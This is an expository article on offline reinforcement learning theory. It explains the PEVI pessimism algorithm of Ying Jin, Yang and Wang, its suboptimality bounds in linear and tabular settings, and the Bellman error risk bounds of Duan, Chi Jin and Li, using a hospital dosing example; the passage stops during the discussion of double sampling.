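# "Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?" and Chi Jin's work on offline RL theory

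## What is offline RL, and who wrote the two papers?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the learner, looks for a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible over time. In online RL, the usual form, the learner acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline RL, which older papers call batch RL, the learner has to find a good way of acting using only a fixed set of records produced by someone else's decisions. The problem arises where trial and error on real people would be expensive or dangerous. Examples in Jiang and Xie's (2025) survey of the theory, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, include clinical trials and online education.

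Two papers at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) study what offline RL can guarantee. Ying Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study a learner that deliberately lowers its value estimates for whatever it has little data on. Duan, Chi Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study how well a learner can estimate and reduce a measure of error called the Bellman error. Chi Jin is a different researcher from Ying Jin and did not write the pessimism paper, although readers often credit him with it.

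### The decision process

The setting in both papers is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a hospital might treat a patient's chronic illness over $H$ visits, where $H$ is called the horizon. At visit $h$, the patient is in some state $s_h$ (test results, weight, symptoms) and the doctor chooses an action $a_h$, here a dose. The reward $r_h$, between 0 and 1, reflects the patient's health over the following weeks. The probabilities of the patient's possible states at the next visit depend only on the visit number, the current state and the dose. The total reward for one course of treatment is between 0 and $H$.

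A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which dose to give in each state at each visit. Its value function is the reward that a patient in state $x$ at visit $h$ can expect from then on, if the doctor follows $\pi$:

$$V_h^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=h}^{H} r_i(s_i,a_i)\,\Big|\,s_h = x\Big].$$

The Q-function $Q_h^{\pi}(x,a)$ is the same expectation, except that the current dose is fixed at $a$ and the policy chooses doses starting at the next visit. It lets us compare individual doses.

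The Bellman operator $\mathbb{B}_h$ connects one visit with the next. It takes any estimate $f$ of what the next state is worth and returns the expected reward now plus the expected value of $f$ at the next visit:

$$(\mathbb{B}_h f)(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_h(s_h,a_h) + f(s_{h+1})\,\big|\,s_h = x,\ a_h = a\big].$$

We can use this operator to compute the best policy $\pi^*$ backwards from the last visit. Nothing follows that visit, so $V^*_{H+1}=0$. At each visit, $Q^*_h = \mathbb{B}_h V^*_{h+1}$ gives the value of every dose. The best dose has the largest $Q^*_h$, and that largest value becomes $V^*_h$. This procedure, called value iteration, requires the true probabilities and rewards. An offline learner doesn't know them, so it must estimate the effect of the Bellman operator from the records.

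Both papers judge the result by its suboptimality, the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi;x) = V_1^{\pi^*}(x) - V_1^{\pi}(x).$$

If the best dosing rule earned 7.5 on average over ten visits and the learned rule earned 6.9, the suboptimality would be 0.6.

### Why a fixed dataset is hard to learn from

Suppose the hospital has records of $K$ patients. Ying Jin and colleagues require only that the records be "compliant" with the decision process: given the recorded state and dose, the reward and the next state must follow the true probabilities. The doctors may have chosen doses however they liked, and may have changed their approach as results came in. This condition is weak by the standards of the field, but it would fail if doctors gave high doses to patients who seemed worse in ways that nobody wrote down. High doses would then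 look more harmful in the records than they are.

A learner can choose badly even with compliant records and only a single visit. Suppose the standard dose helps 70% of patients and appears in the records 400 times. Doctors also tried ten unusual doses on two patients each, and each of these doses helps half of patients. An unusual dose has a one in four chance of helping both of its patients, so the chance that at least one of the ten does so is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. A learner that picks the dose with the best average will therefore almost always pick a bad one. Another thousand cases of the standard dose would not help, because the error comes from the estimates for the unusual doses.

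An online learner makes the same mistake, but it then gives the promising dose to more patients, sees the average fall and tries another dose. An offline learner can't collect more data to check its estimate. With more visits, the overestimate also spreads to earlier ones, because value iteration takes the largest estimate at each visit and passes it back to the one before. An inflated value at visit 8 makes every dose that leads there look better at visit 7.

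Importance sampling judges a new policy without value estimates, by weighting the outcomes of patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. The number of records it needs grows exponentially with the horizon, which Jiang and Xie call the "curse of horizon". If doctors chose between two doses by coin flip at each of ten visits, any fixed sequence of doses would match only one record in 1,024 on average. Value functions can avoid this problem because patients with different histories can reach the same state, and the learner can pool what happened to them from there. The records then need enough examples of the states and doses a policy would encounter, but not of its whole sequences.

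### All-policy and single-policy coverage

Coverage is the name for how well the records do this. Duan and colleagues use the standard definition of the strong version, all-policy coverage. Let $P_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability of that pair in the data. There must be a number $C$, the concentrability coefficient, such that

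$$\frac{P_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le C \quad \text{for all } s, a, h \text{ and every policy } \pi.$$

(For continuous states, it is a ratio of densities.) Suppose all patients start in the same state and doctors gave the highest dose to one in 200 of them at the first visit. The policy that always starts with the highest dose has a ratio of 200 at that visit, so $C$ is at least 200. If no doctor ever gave that dose, no finite $C$ exists. The error in a typical guarantee scales with $\sqrt{C/n}$ for $n$ records, so making $C$ 200 times as large requires 200 times as many records for the same error bound.

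Single-policy coverage requires the same bound for only one good policy, often the best one. The data may contain nothing about other policies. Records from competent doctors could well meet this condition and fail the stronger one. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* that physicians rarely or never make decisions with a poor prognosis, so the coefficient may be enormous even where the records cover good treatment well.

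More careful data collection does not always help either. Jiang and Xie describe a tree-shaped process, where every sequence of actions leads to its own state. Some path must then be rare in any dataset, so $C$ is at least the number of actions to the power $H$. With three doses and ten visits, $C$ is at least 59,049. In some more structured processes, a well-chosen data distribution keeps $C$ small even though there are very many states.

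Researchers made this demanding assumption because it simplifies the proofs. To bound the suboptimality of an ordinary learner, they have to control its estimation errors along the paths of both the best policy and the policy it chooses. The chosen policy depends on randomness in the data, so it can't be known in advance, and the simple solution is to require coverage of every policy the learner might choose. Most theory before 2021 did this. Ying Jin and colleagues cite fifteen papers on learning policies offline, from 2007 to 2020, as examples that need a bounded coefficient of this kind. Duan, Chi Jin and Li also assume a bounded coefficient, as their only condition on the data. The pessimism paper doesn't need this assumption, which is the main difference between the two papers' data requirements.

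### Publication history and Chi Jin's part

Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang posted "Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?" on arXiv on 30 December 2020. Ying Jin was then at Stanford, Yang at Princeton and Wang at Northwestern, and the three declare equal contributions. They published a short version at ICML in July 2021. In a May 2022 revision, they added a variant of the algorithm that splits the data and results for kernel methods, which allow a richer family of value estimates than linear ones. According to Wang's publication list, a long version appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2024.

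Yaqi Duan, Chi Jin and Zhiyuan Li, all at Princeton, published their manuscript, dated 26 March 2021, in the same volume of ICML proceedings.

The confusion is understandable. Jiang and Xie's survey, for instance, cites the pessimism paper and an earlier paper by Chi Jin under the same surname and year, distinguished only by the letters "a" and "b". Yang and Wang had also written with Chi Jin before, and two of those papers are directly relevant to the pessimism paper.

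In the earlier of the two, Chi Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, deal with online learning when there are too many states to list. They assume a linear MDP. Each pair of state and action has a known vector $\phi(x,a)$ of $d$ features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in it:

$$\Pr(s_{h+1}=x'\,|\,x,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(x'), \qquad r_h(x,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\theta_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,a),$$

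where the learner knows neither the $d$ functions $\mu_{h,i}$ (unrelated to the data distribution above) nor the $d$ numbers $\theta_{h,i}$. It follows that the Q-function of every policy is linear in $\phi$ too, so the learner can estimate $d$ weights per step by regression, however many states there are. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case with one feature for each pair.

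To make the learner explore, they add a bonus to each estimate:

$$\beta\,\sqrt{\phi(x,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(x,a)}, \qquad \text{with } \Lambda_h = \lambda I + \sum_{\tau} v_{\tau} v_{\tau}^{\top}.$$

The sum runs over past episodes, and $v_{\tau}$ is the feature vector of the state and action at step $h$ of episode $\tau$. The small constant $\lambda$ stabilises the regression, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the bonus. The bonus is roughly $\beta/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the effective number of observations in the direction of $\phi(x,a)$. In the table case with $\lambda=1$, a dose with 400 cases in a given state gets a bonus of about $\beta/20$, and a dose with two cases gets about $\beta/1.7$. The bonus therefore steers the online learner towards the dose with the least data. Ying Jin, Yang and Wang use the same linear setting and formula, but subtract the term that the online algorithm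 adds.

The other paper is *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* by Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), with Chi Jin as third author and Wang as fourth. It contains an identity for the gap in value between the best policy and the learner's. The error at each step is the Bellman operator applied to the learner's next-step estimate, minus the learner's present estimate. The gap equals the sum of these errors along the best policy's path, minus their sum along the learner's own path, plus a term for the learner's failure to choose the action with the highest estimate, plus random noise. The decomposition at the start of the pessimism paper has the same form without the noise, because it compares only expected values. Cai and colleagues use a different linear model, with features that also depend on the next state, but their identity still applies because it does not rely on linearity.

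Chi Jin contributed to these ideas, but some of them came from earlier work. Jin and colleagues credit the linear assumption to earlier authors and note that bonuses of this form were already common in work on linear bandits, which are decision problems with a single step.

### Pessimism before December 2020

Several practical methods from 2020 already used pessimism. Ying Jin, Yang and Wang mention CQL, by Kumar and colleagues, which lowers the value estimates themselves. They also mention MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, and MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, which first build a model of the environment from the data and then apply pessimism to its predictions. These methods did well in experiments, but the theory was less developed.

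Two papers of that year began to supply it. Liu and colleagues estimate how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and set a threshold. Below it, the algorithm sets the pair's value to zero, the lowest possible. They prove, without assuming that the data cover every policy, that the resulting policy comes close to the best of those that seldom leave the well-recorded region. They also build two tiny decision processes on which earlier methods get worse for a while as the dataset grows, because rare events start to appear in the data and the methods rely on them. Their approach requires a reliable estimate of the data distribution and a hard cut-off that somebody has to choose.

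Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain more generally why overestimates do the damage. Let $f(x)$ be the true worth of an option, $\hat f(x)$ its estimate, $x^*$ the best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \le \inf_x\Big([f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)]\Big) + \sup_x\big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\big).$$

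The first term is small if at least one good option is not seriously underestimated, while the last is small only if no option is badly overestimated. In offline RL the options are policies, and there are far more of them than any dataset can provide information about. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty shrinks the last term but increases the first somewhat, and a full-strength penalty removes the last term from their bound. They confirmed the pattern in a small grid world and ran deep-learning experiments on four simplified Atari-style games. They also argue that ordinary methods will usually do about as badly in practice as the worst case allows, because good policies are rare and most policies are poorly known. This claim about typical problems is plausible, but they do not prove it.

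Buckman and colleagues say that the idea of pessimism is not their contribution. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues had shown that, when there are very many states, pessimism is close to the best any algorithm can do with the same data.

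## How does pessimism make up for missing data?

Pessimism can stop most gaps in a dataset from affecting which policy the learner chooses, though it can't fill them. To show this, Ying Jin and colleagues first work out where an offline learner's losses come from, then subtract a penalty that removes the most dangerous source.

### Three sources of loss

Suppose a learner has used the hospital's records to compute an estimate $\hat Q_h(x,a)$ for every state and dose at every visit. Its policy $\hat\pi$ picks the dose with the highest estimate, and $\hat V_h(x)$ is that highest estimate. The error at visit $h$ is

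$$\iota_h(x,a) = (\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(x,a) - \hat Q_h(x,a).$$

The error $\iota_h$ is the value the true Bellman operator would return from the learner's estimate for the next visit, minus the learner's estimate for the current visit. A negative error is therefore an overestimate. Mistakes inherited from later visits don't count towards $\iota_h$, because both terms contain them.

Write $\hat Q_h(s,\pi_h)$ for the estimate of the dose that policy $\pi$ picks in state $s$. Lemma 3.1 of the paper splits the suboptimality into three sums:

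$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;x) = \underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*_h)-\hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi_h)\big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

The proof uses the identity of Cai and colleagues. Take any policy $\pi$ and follow it from the first visit. At each visit, the gap between $\hat V_h$ and the true value of $\pi$ is the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the estimate for $\pi$'s dose, minus the error $\iota_h$ at that dose, plus the expected gap at the next visit. Adding these up over all visits gives

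$$\hat V_1(x) - V_1^{\pi}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi_h) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\pi_h) - \iota_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

Writing this out once for $\hat\pi$ and once for $\pi^*$, and subtracting the second from the first, gives the lemma.

The optimisation error is never positive here, because $\hat\pi$ always picks the dose with the highest estimate. The intrinsic uncertainty is fairly harmless, because the best policy depends on the patients' illness and not on which records the hospital happens to hold, so overestimates and underestimates along its path tend to cancel.

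The errors don't cancel in the spurious correlation, because the same records determine both the errors and the learned policy. The learner favors doses with high estimates, so it is more likely to choose a dose whose estimate is inflated by chance. If the learner chose its policy with one dataset and measured the errors with another, the spurious correlation would be zero on average in a problem with one decision, provided the estimates were unbiased.

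### An example with two actions

In an example with one state and one decision, action A has a mean reward of 0.5 and appears 400 times in the data, while action B has a mean reward of 0 and appears once. Every reward includes Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the learner does not truncate its estimates. The average reward in the data then has a standard deviation of 0.05 for A and 1 for B.

A learner that picks the higher average picks B about 31% of the time. Each such choice lowers the expected reward by 0.5, so the expected suboptimality is about 0.15. In the decomposition, the average contributions are 0.35 from spurious correlation, 0 from intrinsic uncertainty and −0.20 from optimisation error. When the learner picks B, B's single recorded reward averages about 1.14, although its true mean is 0.

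Suppose the learner now subtracts $2/\sqrt{N}$ from each average, where $N$ is the number of samples. This lowers A's average by 0.1 and B's by 2. The learner then picks B only about 0.8% of the time, and the expected suboptimality falls to about 0.004. The estimate for B is as inaccurate as before, but the learner picks B only if its original average is at least 1.9 higher than A's.

### The PEVI algorithm

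Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) applies the same subtraction to a sequence of decisions. It starts after the last visit with $\hat V_{H+1}=0$ and works backwards. At each visit $h$ it takes four steps:

1. **Regression.** For each recorded patient, add the reward at visit $h$ to the estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ of the state that followed. Fit a function of state and dose to these sums. The result, $\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h\hat V_{h+1}$, is an estimate of what the Bellman operator would return.
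2. **Penalty.** Subtract $\Gamma_h(x,a)$, which is larger where the data say less about that state and dose.
3. **Truncation.** Raise negative results to 0 and lower anything above $H-h+1$ to that number. At visit 8 of 10, for example, only three rewards remain, so no estimate may exceed 3. The result is $\hat Q_h$.
4. **Greedy choice.** In each state, pick the dose with the highest $\hat Q_h$ and record that estimate as $\hat V_h$.

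Without the penalty, this would be ordinary value iteration with estimates in place of the true operator. The penalty has to be an uncertainty quantifier. That is, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

$$\big|(\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h\hat V_{h+1})(x,a) - (\mathbb{B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(x,a)\big| \le \Gamma_h(x,a) \quad\text{for all } x, a \text{ and } h.$$

### Why the loss is at most twice the penalty

Theorem 4.2 holds for any episodic decision process, linear or not. If $\Gamma$ is an uncertainty quantifier, then with probability at least $1-\xi$,

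$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;x) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h]$ is the expected penalty at visit $h$ for a patient who starts in state $x$ and whose doctor follows the best policy.

The proof is short. Suppose the inequality that defines the quantifier holds. The regression estimate is then within $\Gamma_h$ of the true value $\mathbb{B}_h\hat V_{h+1}$, on one side or the other. After the learner subtracts $\Gamma_h$, the estimate is at or below the true value, but by no more than $2\Gamma_h$. Truncation does no harm, because the true value itself lies between 0 and $H-h+1$. The upper limit never comes into play, and raising a negative estimate to 0 only brings it closer to the truth. Therefore

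$$0 \le \iota_h \le 2\,\Gamma_h \quad\text{at every visit, state and dose.}$$

Since no error is negative, the spurious correlation is at most zero. The optimisation error is at most zero as well, because the policy is greedy. Only the intrinsic uncertainty can be positive, and it is at most twice the sum of the expected penalties along the best policy's path.

In the two-action example, the penalty $2/\sqrt N$ bounds both errors at once with probability 91%. When it does, the theorem limits the loss to $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. The only possible losses are 0 and 0.5, so the learner must have picked A. The theorem therefore guarantees that the learner picks A at least 91% of the time, while the true figure is 99.2%.

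When no error is negative, the identity above also implies that $\hat V_1(x) \le V_1^{\hat\pi}(x)$, so the hospital can use the learner's own estimate of its policy's value as a lower bound on the policy's true value.

Nothing in the argument requires $\pi^*$ to be the best policy. The identity holds for every policy, so we can put any other policy $\pi$ in its place:

$$V_1^{\pi}(x) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(x) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Gamma_h] \quad\text{for every policy } \pi.$$

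This matters when the data cover the best policy poorly. Jiang and Xie make the point for problems with a single decision, where the learner can still compete with a good action that has plenty of data. Suppose the best dose has a mean of 0.9 and four records, while another has a mean of 0.8 and 400 records, again with unit noise and a penalty of $2/\sqrt N$. The bound on the loss relative to the best dose is 2, which is too large to be useful. The bound relative to the other dose is 0.2, and that dose's mean is only 0.1 below the best, so the learner loses at most $0.1+0.2=0.3$ relative to the best.

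### Linear MDPs

To run PEVI, somebody has to supply a valid $\Gamma$. Ying Jin and colleagues do this for the linear MDP. There the Bellman operator turns any function of the next state into one that is linear in the features $\phi$, so some true weight vector $w_h$ satisfies $\mathbb{B}_h\hat V_{h+1} = \phi^{\top}w_h$. PEVI estimates it by ridge regression, which is least squares with an extra charge for large weights. Let $v_{\tau}$ be the features of patient $\tau$'s recorded state and dose at visit $h$, and let $y_{\tau}$ be that patient's recorded reward plus the estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ of the state that followed. Then

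$$\hat w_h = \arg\min_w \sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\big(y_{\tau}-v_{\tau}^{\top}w\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

The penalty is the exploration bonus from Chi Jin's online work with its sign reversed:

$$\Gamma_h=\beta\,u_h, \qquad u_h=\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}, \qquad \beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)}, \qquad \lambda=1,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\phi$ stands for $\phi(x,a)$. We can call $u_h$ the width. Ying Jin and colleagues give it a Bayesian reading: its square is roughly proportional to how much one more observation at that state and dose would tell the learner about the weights.

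Theorem 4.4 states that this $\Gamma$ is an uncertainty quantifier for any compliant dataset, so with probability at least $1-\xi$,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;x)\le 2\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u_h].$$

Most of the proof goes into finding a large enough $\beta$. The estimation error at a given state and dose is $\phi^{\top}(w_h-\hat w_h)$. The penalty on large weights contributes at most $H\sqrt d$ times the width to this error, and noise in the records contributes the rest. If $\hat V_{h+1}$ were fixed in advance, a standard concentration inequality would limit the noise's contribution to the order of $H\sqrt d$ times the width as well. But PEVI computes $\hat V_{h+1}$ from the same patients' later visits, so the function and the noise are not independent. The proof therefore bounds the noise for every value function PEVI could produce. Such a function depends on $d$ weights and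 a $d\times d$ matrix, and the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate them all grows as $d^2$. This raises $\beta$ from the order of $H\sqrt d$ to the order of $dH$.

The bound becomes a rate if the records cover the best policy's path well. The precise condition is that, for some constant $c^{\dagger}>0$ and with high probability,

$$\Lambda_h \succeq I + c^{\dagger}K\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi\phi^{\top}] \quad\text{at every visit } h \text{ and for every starting state } x.$$

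In other words, the data contain every combination of features on that path at least in proportion to $K$. Each of the $H$ expected widths is then at most of order $\sqrt{d/K}$. Multiplying by $\beta$ and summing over visits gives a suboptimality of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$, apart from logarithms. To keep the same guarantee, the hospital would need eight times as many patients if the number of features doubled, and sixteen times as many if the number of visits doubled. If the features on the best path span only $r$ dimensions, $d^{3/2}$ falls to $d\sqrt r$. Ying Jin and colleagues derive the same order in $d$, $H$ and $K$ for data that cover every direction of the feature space, so this stronger coverage doesn't improve the rate in their analysis.

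*VIPeR* (2023) simulates this setting on a linear MDP constructed to be hard, with horizons from 20 to 80 and 30 runs each. A greedy linear learner failed to learn from the data. LinLCB, which subtracts a confidence width as PEVI does, did much better, and so did a variant that gets its pessimism from random perturbations. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but an MDP constructed to be hard can't show how often greedy learners fail on ordinary problems.

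### The tabular case

With an ordinary table of states and doses, $\Lambda_h$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are $N_h(x,a)+1$, where $N_h(x,a)$ counts how often the pair appears at visit $h$. Suppose also that transitions are deterministic, so that the best policy follows a single path $(s_h^*,a_h^*)$. Then

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;x)\le 2\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_h(s_h^*,a_h^*)+1}}.$$

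The bound depends only on the visit counts along the best path, so it is the same whether a dose off that path has two records or 2,000. This holds even though the learner doesn't know in advance which path is best, and Ying Jin and colleagues call it an oracle property. The counts for different visits can come from different patients, so no single patient needs to have followed the whole path. PEVI can therefore find a better policy than that of the doctors who produced the records, even if they often chose poorly.

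When transitions are random, the bound depends on single-policy coverage instead of the counts. In slides for a talk on the paper, Ying Jin gives a bound of order $|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}\,H^2\sqrt{\kappa^*/K}$ for independent patients treated under one fixed policy. Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and doses, and $\kappa^*$ is the concentrability coefficient for the best policy alone.

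These results describe how the loss shrinks as data accumulate, but the numbers involved can be very large. With 20 states, three doses and ten visits, $d$ is 60 and $\beta$ is at least 600, ignoring the logarithm. Getting the bound below 1, out of a possible total reward of 10, would take about 144 million records of every state-dose pair on the best path. If a pair has fewer than about 3,600 records, the penalty exceeds 10 and truncation sets the estimate to zero.

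A penalty designed for tables needs far fewer records. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review of the theory, describes a simple version of order $H/\sqrt N$, for which the same calculation gives about 40,000 records per pair, again ignoring logarithms. The review calls even this penalty too pessimistic and recommends replacing $H$ with the estimated standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next state's value. This standard deviation is never larger than $H$ and may be much smaller.

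### Is the guarantee "assumption-free"?

Ying Jin and colleagues call Theorem 4.4 "assumption-free", in quotation marks. The label is fair as far as coverage is concerned, because the theorem holds for every compliant dataset, however lopsided, and the learned policy doesn't have to resemble what the doctors did. Ying Jin's slides use "minimal-assumption", which fits better because the result still depends on other substantial assumptions.

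$\Gamma$ has to be valid at every state and dose, including those that never occur in the data. Theorem 4.2 assumes this, and in the linear MDP the known features make it possible, because records of other doses also carry information about the shared weights. A neural network lacks this structure. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that penalties for individual state-action pairs usually need stronger or additional assumptions. It instead derives a lower bound on the value of each policy as a whole, which requires only completeness, meaning that the Bellman operator maps every function in the learner's class back into that class.

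Rewards and transitions also have to be linear in the features $\phi$. If they are not, there may be no weight vector that reproduces the true values. More data would then shrink the penalty without removing the error, and the penalty would eventually be too small to cover it. For this reason, Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns against applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network. Steier suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. This is a sensible test, but a hospital is unlikely to have the records of randomly chosen doses that it would require.

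Finally, the theorem's bound can be too large to be useful. In the tabular case, a state-action pair on the optimal policy's path with no data has a width of 1 and adds $2\beta$ to the bound, which is more than $H$, the largest possible loss. The $1/\sqrt K$ rate therefore needs a coverage assumption, though only for the optimal policy.

### Splitting the data

The extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in $\beta$ arises because PEVI reuses the same patients at every visit. In the 2022 revision, Ying Jin and colleagues avoid this factor by dividing the $K$ patients into $H$ equal groups and using a different group for each visit's regression. The estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ then comes entirely from other patients, so they can treat it as a fixed function in the proof, and a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt d\,H$ is enough.

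The order of the groups matters if doctors learned from earlier patients. The algorithm uses the earliest group of patients for the last visit, the next group for the visit before that, and so on, so each $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends only on patients treated before those in the next regression.

Splitting leaves each regression with only $K/H$ patients, which makes the widths larger by a factor of $\sqrt H$. Under good coverage, the rate changes from $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$ to $dH^{5/2}/\sqrt K$, so splitting tightens the bound when there are more features than visits. With 60 features and ten visits, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 2.4, but with 100 visits it would grow by about 30%.

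Splitting the data is more valuable for kernel methods, where the number of features may be infinite and a bound over all possible value functions could be very loose. "Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?" replaces $d$ with a measure of how much one could learn about the function from $K/H$ observations. It also assumes that the Bellman operator turns any bounded estimate into a function of limited complexity within the kernel's class. If the kernel's eigenvalues decay exponentially and the data cover the best policy well, the suboptimality still shrinks at the $1/\sqrt K$ rate, up to logarithmic factors. If the eigenvalues decay only polynomially, it shrinks more slowly.

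In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022) reach a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt d\,H$ without dividing the data into $H$ groups. They write $\hat V_{h+1}$ as the true optimal value $V^*_{h+1}$ plus a difference. The optimal value doesn't depend on the data, so the standard inequality applies to it. The difference still needs the looser bound over many functions, but with enough data it is so small that it contributes little. To guarantee that the difference is small everywhere, they assume that the data cover every direction of the feature space, which PEVI does not require.

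## What did Duan, Chi Jin and Li prove about Bellman error?

Supervised learning, which trains a program on examples labeled with the right answer, has a much more mature theory than offline RL. For almost any class of predictors, theorists can bound the excess risk, which is the expected error of the learned predictor minus that of the best predictor in the class. These bounds hold even if no predictor in the class is accurate. Duan, Jin and Li set out to prove similar bounds for offline RL, where most earlier results needed stronger assumptions or covered only particular classes of functions.

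### Bellman error as a substitute for suboptimality

Suppose the learner chooses a candidate $f=(f_1,\dots,f_H)$ from a class $\mathcal F$, where $f_h$ estimates the value of every state and dose at visit $h$. Its policy $\pi_f$ then picks the dose with the highest estimate. Suboptimality is awkward to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. If two doses have estimates of 5.00 and 5.01, raising the lower one by 0.02 changes the policy, while raising it by 0.005 changes nothing. Classification has the same difficulty with counting mistakes, and the usual remedy is to minimise a smoother "surrogate" loss. Duan and colleagues use the Bellman error:

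$$\mathcal E(f)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\mu_h}\Big[\big(f_h-\mathbb B_hV_{f_{h+1}}\big)^2\Big],\qquad V_{f_{h+1}}(s)=\max_a f_{h+1}(s,a).$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the distribution of states and doses in the data at visit $h$, and $f_{H+1}=0$. Lemma 3.2 connects this quantity to suboptimality. If the data satisfy all-policy coverage with coefficient $C$, then

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1)\le 2H\sqrt{C\,\mathcal E(f)}.$$

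The proof starts from nearly the same decomposition as the pessimism paper. The suboptimality is at most the sum of the gaps $f_h-\mathbb B_hV_{f_{h+1}}$ along the learned policy's path, minus their sum along the best policy's path. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of each sum is at most $\sqrt H$ times the square root of the total expected squared gap on that path. The expected squared gap on either path is at most $C$ times the expected squared gap on the data. Each sum is therefore at most $H\sqrt{C\,\mathcal E(f)}$ in absolute value, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

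With ten visits, $C=4$ and a typical gap of 0.01, the bound is 0.4 out of a possible total reward of 10. With $C=200$, it rises to 2.8. The lemma requires the data to cover both the learned policy and the best one, while pessimism requires coverage of only the best one.

Duan and colleagues point out that their condition is stronger than necessary. The data need to cover only the best policy and the greedy policies of the candidates in $\mathcal F$, and only well enough to control the gaps those candidates can produce. For linear functions, if the Bellman operator keeps them linear, covering every direction of the feature space is enough. This is still much more than covering one good policy.

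### The double-sampling problem

To estimate the Bellman error from records, the obvious approach is to replace the Bellman operator with what happened to each patient:

$$\hat L(f)=\frac{1}{nH}\sum\big(f_h(s,a)-r-V_{f_{h+1}}(s')\big)^2,$$

where $s'$ is the recorded next state and there are $n$ records for each visit. This loss can favor the wrong values even with unlimited data.

For example, take a process with two steps and one action. The first step pays nothing and leads to one of two equally likely states. At the second step, one of these states pays 0 and the other pays 1. The correct value at the start is 1/2. Compare the correct values with a candidate that also has 1/2 at the start but assigns 1/4 and 3/4 to the two later states:

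| | Correct values (0 and 1) | Wrong values (1/4 and 3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss at step 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Squared loss at step 2 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Average squared loss | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| True Bellman error | 0 | 1/32 |

The wrong values have half the loss of the correct ones. If both later states are equally common in the data, no other values have a lower loss, so a learner with unlimited data would choose these wrong values.

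The bias comes from the randomness of the next state. On average, the squared loss equals the Bellman error plus the variance of $V_{f_{h+1}}(s')$, averaged over the steps. Jiang and Xie explain that supervised learning doesn't have this bias because the noise in its labels is the same for every predictor, and so doesn't affect which one has the lowest loss. In offline RL, the label $r+V_{f_{h+1}}(s')$ contains the candidate's own estimate of the next state's value. The loss therefore favors candidates that assign similar values to all possible next states, whether or not those states are equally good.

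Two independent next states for each record would remove the bias. If $s'$ and $\tilde s'$ both follow the same state and action, half the squared difference between their values equals the variance on average. The corrected loss is

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{DS}}(f)=\frac1{nH}\sum\Big[\big(f_h(s,a)-r-V_{f_{h+1}}(s')\big)^2-\tfrac12\big(V_{f_{h+1}}(s')-V_{f_{h+1}}(\tilde s')\big)^2\Big].$$

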